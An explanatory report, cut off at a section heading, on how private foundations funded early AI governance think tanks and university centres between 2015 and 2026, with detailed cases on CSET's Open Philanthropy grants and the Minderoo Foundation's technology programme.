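# Private foundations and the first AI governance institutions, 2015 to 2026

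## How private foundations pay for policy work, and why AI drew them in

AI governance means the laws, rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. Between about 2015 and 2020, private foundations and wealthy donors paid for many of the field's first think tanks, university centres, conferences and policy programmes. Most of these donors were American, so US tax law shaped what they could fund and what they had to disclose. British and Australian foundations also took part, under their own countries' rules.

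### Foundations and the alternatives to them

American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. The IRS, the US tax authority, counts churches, hospitals, schools and universities as public charities, along with organisations that raise money from many sources. A private foundation usually has one main source of money, such as a family or company, and mostly makes grants instead of running its own programmes. Universities and most think tanks are public charities, so the typical grant in this history goes from a private foundation to a public charity.

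A rich donor does not have to set up a foundation. One alternative is a donor-advised fund, an account inside a public charity. The IRS treats the charity as the legal owner of the money once it is given, but the donor can still advise where it goes. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Private Foundation Tax Could Change Charitable Giving*. Another alternative is an ordinary company owned by the donor. It gets no charitable tax exemption, but it has no payout requirement, may lobby, and does not have to publish a list of its grants. Omidyar Network, the giving organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, combines such a company with a charity.

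### The payout and the limits on lobbying

A private foundation has to spend money every year. The IRS formula starts from 5 percent of the foundation's assets, after excluding those it uses directly for charitable work and subtracting any debt it took on to buy the rest. For a foundation with $1 billion in investments and no debt, that is roughly $50 million a year. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls short pays a 30 percent tax on the shortfall, and a further 100 percent if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice. It may, however, set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

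Big foundations seem to treat the 5 percent minimum almost as a target. *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the largest ones only just exceed it. *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026) put the assets of private foundations at nearly $2 trillion, so a 5 percent payout would be about $100 billion a year. The article also noted that the administration was considering new taxes on foundations. They already pay a tax on investment income, and the 2025 tax law left out a House proposal to raise it, according to the Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*.

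A public charity may lobby within limits, but a private foundation owes tax on any money it spends on lobbying. The IRS counts both direct approaches to legislators and "grassroots" campaigns that work through the public. The initial tax is 20 percent of the amount spent. A manager who knowingly agrees to the spending, without reasonable cause, owes another 5 percent, up to $10,000.

The restriction on lobbying covers only attempts to influence legislation, which does not include agency regulations. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* gives two examples. Meeting a senior official of the Environmental Protection Agency to discuss proposed clean air rules is not lobbying, but asking the same official to testify to Congress in favour of renewing the Clean Air Act is. Much early AI governance work, such as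 voluntary standards, company principles and advice to agencies, is clearly permitted under this definition.

A separate exception lets a foundation pay for what the IRS calls "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". The work may argue for a position if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The IRS illustrates this with two imaginary studies of pesticides. One backs bills to ban pesticides but collects only evidence of danger, so it fails the test. The other also urges legislators to act promptly, but it passes because it weighs the costs and benefits for people, animals and crops. By the same logic, a foundation can pay for a report that calls for a law on facial recognition if the report presents the other side's facts fairly. The foundation cannot send the report only to people interested in one side, or time part of a series to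 influence a particular bill.

The study may even include a limited call to action. Under the definitions in federal regulations (eCFR), a text that only identifies the legislators who oppose its view or are undecided does not "directly" encourage readers to act, so it may still qualify as research.

### The terms of a grant

A recipient may spend a general support grant as it sees fit, while a project grant pays for a stated piece of work. The difference matters for independence and changes how the lobbying rules apply.

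A foundation has little to check when it gives general support. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* allows such a grant even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits a foundation's total grants to a project in a given year to the part of that year's project budget that is not for lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a charity planning a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation can safely give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, then $20,000 of the grant is taxed at 20 percent, and the tax is $4,000.

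Many of the new AI institutions could not have taken general support in this legal sense. According to the Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023), a guide from an American association of advocacy groups, money for one programme inside a larger charity must be a project grant. A university's AI centre is such a programme, and so is a project with a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds and pays out money for a project with no legal body of its own. A foundation can still define the project broadly ("research on AI and society") and leave the staff nearly as free as general support would.

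A project grant also does not prevent researchers from testifying before Congress. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a university uses part of a research grant to send someone to testify on a specific bill. The foundation owes no tax because it did not earmark the money for lobbying and the university's budget included no lobbying.

A foundation's power over a recipient depends on how long the grant lasts and how it is paid out. Foundations often promise money for several years and pay it yearly, after reading a report from the recipient. The Code of Federal Regulations gives them a legal reason to read carefully. Suppose a foundation promises $120,000 over three years to a project with a yearly budget of $100,000, half of it for lobbying. After paying the first $40,000, the foundation learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying. The first payment is not taxed, because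 the foundation reasonably trusted the budget. If it pays the second $40,000 anyway and the charity does the same again, all but $10,000 of that payment is taxed. The foundation therefore has good reason to stop paying. The regulations also let it reserve a right to renegotiate if a project departs substantially from the agreed terms. A foundation can use these same powers when it dislikes a recipient's findings.

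Some recipients also take the donor's name. Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society became the Berkman Klein Center in 2016, after a gift from the lawyer and businessman Michael Klein. Sharing a name ties the reputations of donor and recipient together for as long as the recipient keeps it, which can be long after the money is spent.

### What the public return contains

Every private foundation files a yearly return, Form 990-PF, which anyone may read. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) require the foundation to list each grant it paid during the year and, separately, each grant it approved that year but had not yet paid. The foundation must state the purpose of each grant, and the word "grant" alone is not acceptable. It ticks a box if it gives only to charities it has chosen in advance and doesn't consider unsolicited applications.

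The return also lists what the foundation pays its officers and directors, and what it pays its five highest-paid other employees and five highest-paid outside professionals if they receive more than $50,000 each. In a separate part of the form, the foundation describes the four largest programmes it runs itself and gives their costs. Such programmes include conferences, public policy research, and technical advice to a government body that has asked for it in writing.

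Foundations must also disclose who gave them their money, which the IRS does not require of most other exempt organisations, as its *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains. As a result, a reader can follow money out of a foundation, but it is much harder to trace a think tank's funding back to its donors, especially where a donor used a company or a donor-advised fund.

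Foundations do not have to report their grant agreements, so conditions about publication, naming or early termination usually stay private. Fiscal sponsorship hides more information. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability*, a sponsored project can take tax-deductible donations without filing its own return. In July 2026 the committee voted 23 to 15 for a bill that would make sponsors disclose certain projects.

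### Four forms of institution

The money for AI governance took four main forms, and they differ mostly in how far the donor stands from the work.

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and give it out through a single decision-making process. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which opened in January 2017 with $27 million, worked this way. According to Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the Miami Foundation administered the fund, which planned no open call for applications. Pooling reduces any one donor's influence, but researchers whom none of the donors knew had no open process for applying.

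When a foundation funds a university centre, the university employs the staff and holds the grant. One example is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, named after the British foundation that paid for it. The university's customs on academic freedom protect the centre's researchers, but many posts at such centres last only as long as the grant.

Some think tanks get most of their money from one funder. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in Washington in 2019, largely with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The think tank is also part of Georgetown University, but it differs from an ordinary university centre because it focuses on advising government and relied at the start on one main funder.

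Some foundations run in-house programmes, hiring their own policy staff as well as giving grants. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, ran one on technology. In-house policy staff answer to the board that controls the money.

### The setting in 2015 and 2016

In 2015 hardly anyone worked in AI policy, and companies were hiring the people who understood the technology. Early that year Uber hired about forty researchers and engineers from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

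Companies also moved early to build institutions. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings firms together with researchers, media organisations and civil society groups to develop good practice. Apple joined in 2017. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports that companies contribute through charitable donations, public-interest partners pay no dues, and a growing share of the funding comes from philanthropy. Some critics have found the Partnership too close to industry. Leibowicz, who worked on its projects, answers that most of its partners are civil society organisations and that its board balances the two sides. That is a fair point about representation, but it leaves open how much influence the paying members have.

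In its list of other important contributions from the preceding year, Knight Foundation named the White House, the Partnership on AI, Data & Society (a research institute in New York), AI Now (then a new research initiative), and AI100 (a long-running study based at Stanford).

Several events in 2016 made the subject feel urgent. In May the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. It found that in one Florida county the software had wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company behind the software disputed the analysis. The British vote to leave the European Union followed in June and the US presidential election in November, both amid misinformation on social media. Donors to the 2017 fund looked back on these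 events in a Knight Foundation text that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, and one recalled "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all". The dates fit their account, but the donors were explaining a decision they had already made, so they may have made it sound more orderly than it was.

Other donors worried that machines more capable than people could bring catastrophe, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and Open Philanthropy's interest grew largely out of the same worry. So from the beginning, donors had at least two ideas of what the problem was.

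### Why the money went to universities

To funders, field building means paying for people, jobs, courses, meetings and journals so that a subject becomes an established area of work. They often give large grants to a few universities or think tanks, called anchor institutions, and hope that a field grows around them. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation did this for cybersecurity policy with grants to universities in 2014, and it later became one of the donors to the AI fund.

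Foundations had understandable reasons to repeat this approach. Universities last, can turn a temporary post into a permanent one, and train students who go on to work in government and industry. They also had computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers on the same campus, when the obvious alternative source of expertise was the companies themselves. Knight Foundation made roughly this case for the fund's two anchors, the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, saying they could bring together voices that an industry-driven effort might not. Convenience probably mattered too, since a foundation with a payout to meet and a small staff can oversee two grants of several million dollars more easily than two hundred small ones.

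The drawback of starting a field in two or three rich universities is that it tends to take on their interests and social circles. This approach also depends on the university taking over the costs once the funder stops paying, which the funder usually cannot compel.

### What independence means

People who argue about whether foundation-funded research is independent often mean different things by "independent". Independence can be divided into freedom to choose questions, freedom to publish the answers, and the ability to survive without the funder.

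An institution can be free to choose its topics, free to publish its findings, or able to survive the loss of a donor without having all three. A think tank with a large general support grant may choose its own topics and publish whatever it finds, but still have to close within a year if its only donor leaves. A professor with a permanent post can keep working after any donor leaves, yet may spend three years on a question that a foundation wrote. Freedom to publish is the hardest of the three to observe from outside, because tax returns don't show whether someone softened a paper or never wrote it.

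The law defines control much more narrowly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation controls a charity if the foundation and people connected with it can, by combining their votes or positions of authority, make the charity act on legislation or prevent it from doing so. A think tank could get nine-tenths of its income from one foundation and still easily fall outside this definition if nobody from that foundation sits on its board.

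Even full independence in all three parts would not guarantee a range of views, because a funder that picks researchers who already agree with it has no need to interfere. This is a selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded work that comes from the funder's choice of people rather than from pressure on them after they are funded.

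## What grant records show: think tanks and university centres founded with foundation money

Funders publish grant records with dates and amounts. These records show fairly reliably who promised how much to whom. They are less reliable on how much the funder actually paid, and they contain almost nothing on whether the money bought influence.

### The main institutions

The table lists eight institutions and programmes that foundations started or greatly enlarged in these years. The amounts are those that funders announced, which may differ from what they paid.

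| Institution or programme | Main funder | Host | Start | Amount and term | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million over five years, then $46.92 million in two grants in 2021 | Operating, with a changed group of donors |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | University of Cambridge, with partner universities | 2016 | £10 million over ten years | Original ten-year term ends in 2026 |
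| Ada Lovelace Institute | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation, London | 2018 | £5 million over five years | Operating; Nuffield kept funding it after the first five years |
| AI Now Institute | Several foundations and, early on, companies | New York University at first | 2017 | No single founding grant | Operating outside the university |
| Data & Society | Microsoft at the start, then several foundations | Independent, New York | 2014 | No single founding grant from a foundation | Operating |
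| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Pooled fund | Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab | 2017 | $27 million | Ended in 2022 |
| Minderoo's university network | Minderoo Foundation | Universities in Britain, the US and Australia | 2020 | Separate grants to each university | Minderoo's in-house programme has ended |
| Hewlett's cyber programme | Hewlett Foundation | Universities and think tanks | 2014 | $45 million to three universities at the start | Still making grants in December 2023 |

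Data & Society fits the list only loosely, since a company paid to start it and foundations funded it later. Hewlett's programme covered cybersecurity in general, but it also funded some work on AI. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* record of December 2023 lists a grant to CSET under the programme label "Cyber".

CSET's founding grant came to $11 million a year, while the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute each started with about £1 million a year. AI Now and Data & Society had to raise money from more sources, which is more work but probably also means that no single donor could close them by withdrawing.

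### CSET's founding grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million to Georgetown for a new think tank on security and emerging technology, starting with AI. Luke Muehlhauser announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) on 28 February, the same day as the university. He was the "grant investigator", the member of staff who looks into a possible grant and makes the case for it to senior colleagues. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university was chosen over several other top-25 universities to host the centre because of its place in Washington's policy world and its interest in ethics.

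Open Philanthropy gave its reasons on its grant page, *Georgetown University*. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, through spending or regulation, and thought the details of their response could matter a great deal. So it wanted policymakers to have good advisers before the demands arrived.

It also made a more specific criticism, that people in national security cared too much about keeping a technological lead. It argued that a lead does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which appear only when many parts of a system interact, such as arms races and the pressure on a country to strike first before it loses its weapons. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers worse.

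Open Philanthropy took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report that the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote for another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had also paid for outreach about the report, and Danzig later became a small donor to CSET. None of this is improper, but it suggests that a fairly small group of people agreed on what the problem was before CSET existed.

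The grant depended heavily on one person, Jason Matheny, who had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked people in defence, intelligence and policy about his reputation and concluded that he was respected and credible. They spoke on background, so their names and words are not public.

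It also valued his outlook, describing him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and judging that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. The founding team included Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

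This is very direct evidence of a selection effect, because the funder wrote that it chose a leader partly because he shared its views. The effect may still be modest, since a funder with quite different concerns could plausibly have chosen someone with Matheny's record in government.

Open Philanthropy listed four risks:

- It might be too early to give useful advice, since the benefits and dangers of advanced AI were still speculative.
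- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on regulation too soon, which could do harm.
- Matheny might leave. The funder would then "need to reconsider" its support for CSET's plans.
- New organisations usually run into trouble that nobody foresaw.

It went ahead under what it calls a "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a large scale. It acknowledged that the grant was large by its own standards. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made $39.3 million in charitable disbursements in the year to June 2018, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The promise to Georgetown six months later was larger than that total, though the couple could also give through other bodies.

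### The grants of 2021

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in general support and still named Matheny as CSET's leader. In August it recommended another $38.92 million in general support over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

Between the two grants, Matheny left for a post in the White House and Murdick took over. This was the event that was supposed to make the funder reconsider. It may have done so, but its published record shows only a grant of $38.92 million, almost five times the size of the previous one. In the four-sentence entry for that grant, the funder mentions neither Matheny's departure nor CSET's performance. The centre may have become less dependent on its founder than the funder had feared, or the funder may have found it hard to stop funding an institution it had just built. The entry doesn't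 contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

The three grants add up as follows:

$55 million + $8 million + $38.92 million = $101.92 million

CSET's own figures differ slightly. In an announcement that EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates to 25 August 2021, CSET reported that Open Philanthropy had agreed with the university to increase its grant by $42 million, taking total funds to "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025. The $42 million increase is $3.08 million more than the August grant, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

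If the increase came on top of the earlier $63 million, the total would be $105 million. If the $42 million included the January grant, the total would be $97 million, which fits "more than $100 million" only if other donors' money counts too. The extra $3 million could be a smaller grant without its own page, or the signed agreement could differ from the published recommendation. Neither organisation has published an explanation, so $101.92 million, the total supported by the grant pages, is the safer figure.

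Murdick said the funding let CSET's researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". Five years of flexible money makes it believable that they were free to choose their own questions. CSET still depended on the donor for its survival, however, because that donor supplied nearly all its money.

### Other donors, and the money since 2025

The Hewlett Foundation was the most regular of the smaller donors. It gave $2 million over two years from November 2019 for CyberAI, a programme on AI and cybersecurity, according to a Hewlett Foundation record. In March 2022 it made a three-year grant of $3 million. Its next grants were much smaller, at $300,000 in December 2023 and $275,000 in October 2024. The four grants total $5.575 million.

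The Rockefeller Foundation made a narrower kind of grant. Its *Georgetown University* record lists $250,000 for meetings and research on how the federal government might use generative AI, from November 2023 to February 2025.

CSET publishes its donors in bands instead of exact amounts. In its annual report for 2023, CSET placed Open Philanthropy alone in a band of $100 million and over. No other donor had given more than $6 million. The bands are wide, but they are enough for a rough calculation. If every other donor gave the most its band allowed, Open Philanthropy had provided about 82 percent of the money on the list. If they all gave the least, it had provided about 95 percent. (This uses $101.92 million for Open Philanthropy and treats the one anonymous entry as a single donor.)

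A year later that calculation was no longer possible. In CSET's *2024 Annual Report* the top band started at $10 million. Open Philanthropy was still the only donor in it, but a new reader could not tell whether it had given twice or twenty times as much as the next donor. The change may have an innocent reason, such as consistency with other donor lists, but it hides how much more Open Philanthropy gave than anyone else, which is the most important fact about CSET's finances.

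The 2025 donors look very different. CSET (2026) lists Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the top band of $1 million and over. Eric Schmidt, Hewlett, the NobleReach Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation came next. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave between $15,000 and $99,999 each, and the chip company NVIDIA gave less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy is not on the list under its old or new name.

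This absence supports only limited conclusions. The 2021 agreement was meant to last until 2025, so Open Philanthropy may have paid everything it owed before that year began, and CSET could go on spending the money afterwards. The list also doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy turned down a renewal or CSET never asked for one. The fall in income can't be calculated, because the top 2025 band has no upper limit. The smallest total that fits the bands is about $2.4 million.

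The change coincided with a new leader, Toner, who became interim executive director in September 2025 and reviewed the centre's strategy. In September 2026, CSET's *Funding Policy* still listed all past donors together, with Open Philanthropy at the top under its old name.

That policy commits CSET to setting its own research agenda, partly in response to questions from policymakers, and to taking money only from donors who respect its independence. Staff must declare outside interests, which CSET reviews twice a year. The rules deal mainly with staff conflicts of interest and set no limit on the share of income that may come from one donor, which was the larger issue for most of CSET's history.

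### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy's grant pages almost always say it "recommended" a grant, using the word in a legal sense. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the company that employs most of its staff usually recommends grants to a related grantmaking body or to an outside partner, such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, rather than paying them itself. The partner then does its own legal checks and makes the formal decision.

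In practice, the decision comes earlier, when senior staff conditionally approve a grant. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have received money, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

Because of this division of labour, searching tax returns for "Open Philanthropy" as the payer will miss most of these grants. Even the right return does not show who chose the grants. Good Ventures reported no employees in the year to June 2023, and each of its four officers worked about one hour a week. Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants, worked for a different organisation.

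Name changes make the search harder. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving over $4 billion with Moskovitz and Tuna, and said it wanted to work with many more donors. It had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

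Coefficient Giving has also become less open. It used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that "radical transparency didn't scale well" and that transparency was no longer the centrepiece of its identity. Each of its programmes became a separate fund that other donors can join, and the funds' own sets of featured grants replaced the single central database.

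Open Philanthropy stopped explaining its grants in detail by default in September 2016, according to a note added to *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, so its long page on CSET's founding grant in 2019 was an exception. From mid-2025 the organisation stopped producing even short summaries, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The grant records therefore contain much less detail for 2026 than for 2019, although the sums have grown.

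### Promises, payments and double counting

A funder can record a grant when it promises the money or when it pays, and for a grant of several years these dates can be far apart. Candid, an American organisation that collects data on about three million grants a year, says in its *Grants data fact sheet* that most entries in its database are payments. When a funder supplies the promised amount instead, Candid records the whole sum under the year of the promise, so a five-year grant of $5 million made in 2020 counts as $5 million for 2020 and nothing afterwards. A chart of yearly giving can therefore show a sharp rise and fall while the recipient's income stays flat.

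The Good Ventures Foundation's tax return, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, records $369.4 million in grants for the year to June 2023 but only $320.9 million paid out in cash, a difference of $48.4 million. Over the same year, the foundation's "grants payable", the money it had promised but not yet paid, rose by $46.9 million, from $141.3 million to $188.2 million. That increase accounts for nearly all of the difference.

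CSET's grants are easy to double-count. Cause IQ, a company that compiles tax filings, lists a $17.89 million payment from Good Ventures to Georgetown, and Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* dates it to 2023. The payment is more likely an instalment of money promised in 2019 or 2021 than a fourth grant, so adding it to the other three, for a total of $119.81 million, would probably count the same money twice. The filing does not link the payment to a particular promise, so outsiders cannot be certain which one it belongs to.

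The same grant can also appear in two databases. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University* describes the $55 million grant in nearly the same words as Open Philanthropy's page, because Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and Good Ventures was its funding partner. Anyone who combined the two lists without checking for duplicates would count the grant twice, for a total of $110 million.

Regranting is a third way to count money twice. CSET's Foundational Research Grants programme funds other groups, including the nonprofit OpenMined, which used its grant in 2024 to help arrange a test of an Anthropic system with the British government. If a foundation gives CSET a dollar and CSET gives it to OpenMined, that dollar appears twice in a list of all grants.

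Candid deals with this by excluding from its overall totals any grant to an organisation that also appears in the data as a grantmaker. Candid acknowledges that this creates the opposite error, because the rule also removes grants that the recipient kept for its own work. Georgetown passes on money to many other institutions, mostly as shares of research projects. If it appeared in the data as a grantmaker, CSET's entire founding grant could be missing from the total.

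### Short purpose lines

Most grant records give little detail about what the money is for. The Gates Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) record is typical. It lists a "committed amount" of $1,716,031 over 30 months "to expand use of privacy technology", but not which part of the university received the grant or whether the work was technical, legal or political. In the tax filings, the only description of the $17.89 million payment was the centre's name.

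This affects any attempt to add up all foundation spending on AI governance. Candid uses software to classify most grants by title and description. If these are too vague, the grant takes the recipient's classification, which for Georgetown would presumably be that of a university. Millions of dollars for AI policy could then be counted as higher education. Grantable's *Georgetown University* similarly attributes $20.4 million to Good Ventures in filings for 2024 to 2025 without separating CSET's share from the rest of the university's.

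Grant labels can also be misleading. Open Philanthropy called its 2021 grants to CSET "general support", and Hewlett used the label "General Support/Program". CSET is part of a university, so under American tax law these were probably project grants, as described earlier. The funders meant that the centre could spend the money as it liked within its own field.

Candid's figures for American foundations also take about two years to become complete, so a full count of 2025 grants will not be possible until roughly the end of 2027. For other countries, Candid relies mainly on what funders and partners choose to report, and it does not know what share of grantmaking it is missing. This makes British and Australian funding, including grants from Leverhulme, Nuffield and Minderoo, harder to compare with American funding than the table above might suggest.

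### What recipients can change, and what stays private

Open Philanthropy's grant pages can reflect input from the grantee. CSET staff reviewed the pages for the founding grant and the January 2021 grant before publication, and both pages disclose this. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team usually wrote a draft and the grant investigator approved it. The investigator could then send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggested corrections.

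Grantees' review of write-ups before publication was probably often light fact-checking, but Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of transparency* mentions cases in which discussion and negotiation went on for weeks or even months. This matters for reading the list of risks on the CSET page, which contains worries that a recipient could comfortably see in public: the field is young, regulation might come too early, and the leader might leave. Any doubts Open Philanthropy had about a particular member of the team are unlikely to have appeared there. The practice has since changed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, grantees will not normally see the text in advance unless they ask.

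The organisation publishes almost all of its grants but withholds some for reasons of safety, privacy or "impact". Its example of an impact exception is a grantee working on a contentious political issue, whose opponents could use the information to prepare. This is a reasonable policy for a funder, but it makes political grants more likely than others to be missing from the records, and AI policy has become steadily more political since 2019.

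The grant agreements are also private. The published material does not show the schedule of payments to CSET, the grounds on which the funder could stop paying, or whether the agreement contained anything about Matheny. By default, Coefficient Giving does not ask grantees for formal written reports, and for most grants the investigator checks progress in a call or a short form about every six months. When a grant nears its end, staff carry out a new investigation to decide whether to renew it. The internal record of that investigation is not public either, though it is probably the most important document for a centre with one dominant donor.

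### Influence

CSET makes large claims about its work. In its 2021 announcement, CSET counted more than 120 reports and listed citations by the White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Former staff had gone to the National Security Council and other parts of government. In its report for 2023, it wrote that its research and contacts had helped lay the groundwork for the 2022 law that put billions of dollars into American chip production.

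These are CSET's own claims, partly addressed to donors, and they cannot be tested with grant records. The records show only that the money came before the law. Congress had other reasons to act on chips, including widely reported semiconductor shortages, and might have passed much the same law without CSET. Some of the claims are still plausible, because a centre with more than 50 full-time staff, many with government experience, probably had some effect.

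The records also don't show whether the funder influenced CSET. In 2019, Open Philanthropy complained that Washington was too focused on technological superiority. Some of CSET's most prominent work since then has been about how to keep advanced chip technology from China, which seems to reflect the same focus. The researchers may have followed their own judgement and the funder let them, which would be good evidence of independence. Or the funder may have come to see export controls as a way to reduce the dangers it worried about, and been pleased with the result. The grant records would list the same amounts, dates and purposes in either case.

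## A case history: the Minderoo Foundation's own technology policy programme

Grant records show little of what a funder does besides give money. Following one funder for several years can show some of the rest. The Minderoo Foundation is a useful case because its in-house programme, Frontier Technology, paid scholars to study the big technology companies while also campaigning against some of those companies. Within about four years the programme had disappeared from the foundation's website, even though the foundation was getting richer.

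### How the programme began

Andrew and Nicola Forrest founded Minderoo in 2001 as a children's charity. Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes its technology programme, Frontier Technology, as the foundation's newest initiative. *Top Australian official attended secret tech meet funded by mining tycoon* (Cropp, 2024) reports that the programme began in November 2019 after two conferences on AI governance.

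The foundation thought it had only two to five years to shape how AI would be governed. It recruited Julia Powles, a technology law scholar who had worked at Cornell Tech and New York University, to lead the programme. It wanted to be "an actor, rather than merely a convenor", and it already had firm views, including that nobody should build machines without an off switch and that company directors should stay liable for actions their software makes possible.

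Minderoo justified its involvement by arguing that technology companies paid for much of the work on AI ethics, so many projects "suffer from industry capture". Minderoo's own money came from mining instead. But it also claimed to have "no vested interests in any specific technology policy or outcome", which is harder to accept given Andrew Forrest's legal disputes with Facebook.

The programme was small by the foundation's standards. Minderoo spent A$109.6 million on projects and partnerships in the year to June 2021, according to its *2020/21 Financial Report* (2021). Its main technology grants totalled A$20 million over five years, an average of A$4 million a year, or less than 4 percent of the 2020–21 figure. The same grants paid for whole centres at the universities, so the universities had much more to lose than Minderoo did if the relationship ended.

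### Five university centres

In 2020, Minderoo announced A$20 million (about US$14 million) in "initial grants" for the Tech Impact Network. Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'* lists the five recipients.

| Centre | University | Announced amount | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab | Western Australia | A$4.8 million | Legal reform, especially for countries that import their technology |
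| Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power | UCLA | US$2.9 million | Technology, power and society |
| Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | Cambridge | Not given separately | Public understanding, work, trust and the environmental costs of technology |
| Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society | New York University | Not given separately | The network's shared themes |
| Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance | Oxford | Not given separately | Experimental grants to widen the study of AI ethics |

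Amounts are known for only two of the grants, those to the University of Western Australia and UCLA. UCLA's grant was worth about A$4.1 million at the announcement's exchange rate. If both grants came out of the A$20 million, about A$11 million was left for Cambridge, Oxford, New York and any shared costs.

The lab in Western Australia passed some of its work to other institutions, starting with projects on private law remedies (University of Sydney), public law protections (Australian National University), and data governance in professional sport (Australian Academy of Science). At UCLA, the money went to an existing centre whose founders, Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah Roberts, wanted to hold the makers of unjust technologies to account, according to MyNewsLA. The Oxford fund, part of the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI, supported work from a wider range of disciplines.

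Two of the directors already had ties to Minderoo. Powles, whom Minderoo had hired to lead Frontier Technology, became director of the lab in Western Australia. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* called her the "architect" of the whole network, so one of the two grants of known size went to a lab run by the person who had designed the scheme. She had joined the lab's university in 2019 on a separate appointment, so her post there probably did not depend on the grant. Gina Neff, then at Oxford, led a study of AI at work that Minderoo released with the Oxford launch. She was later appointed to run the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, whose announcement, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre*, included a statement from Andrew Forrest.

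Minderoo reported in 2019 that it was considering ideas from many of the world's major universities. The launch announcements name only the winners, so it is hard to judge how open the selection was.

The Cambridge centre's early work is the best documented. The centre opened formally in September 2021 and had eight core staff by the following spring. In autumn 2021 the head and clerk of a parliamentary committee asked it to help run a workshop on Britain's draft Online Safety Bill. Thirty-two people came, including officials, regulators and company staff. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022) claims that the committee's report included many of the centre's written recommendations, such as clearer definitions of harm. This is the centre's own account, and other witnesses may have asked for the same things. Still, the committee approached the centre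 in its first full year, which suggests that the Cambridge name and the staff mattered a good deal.

### The programme's own campaigns

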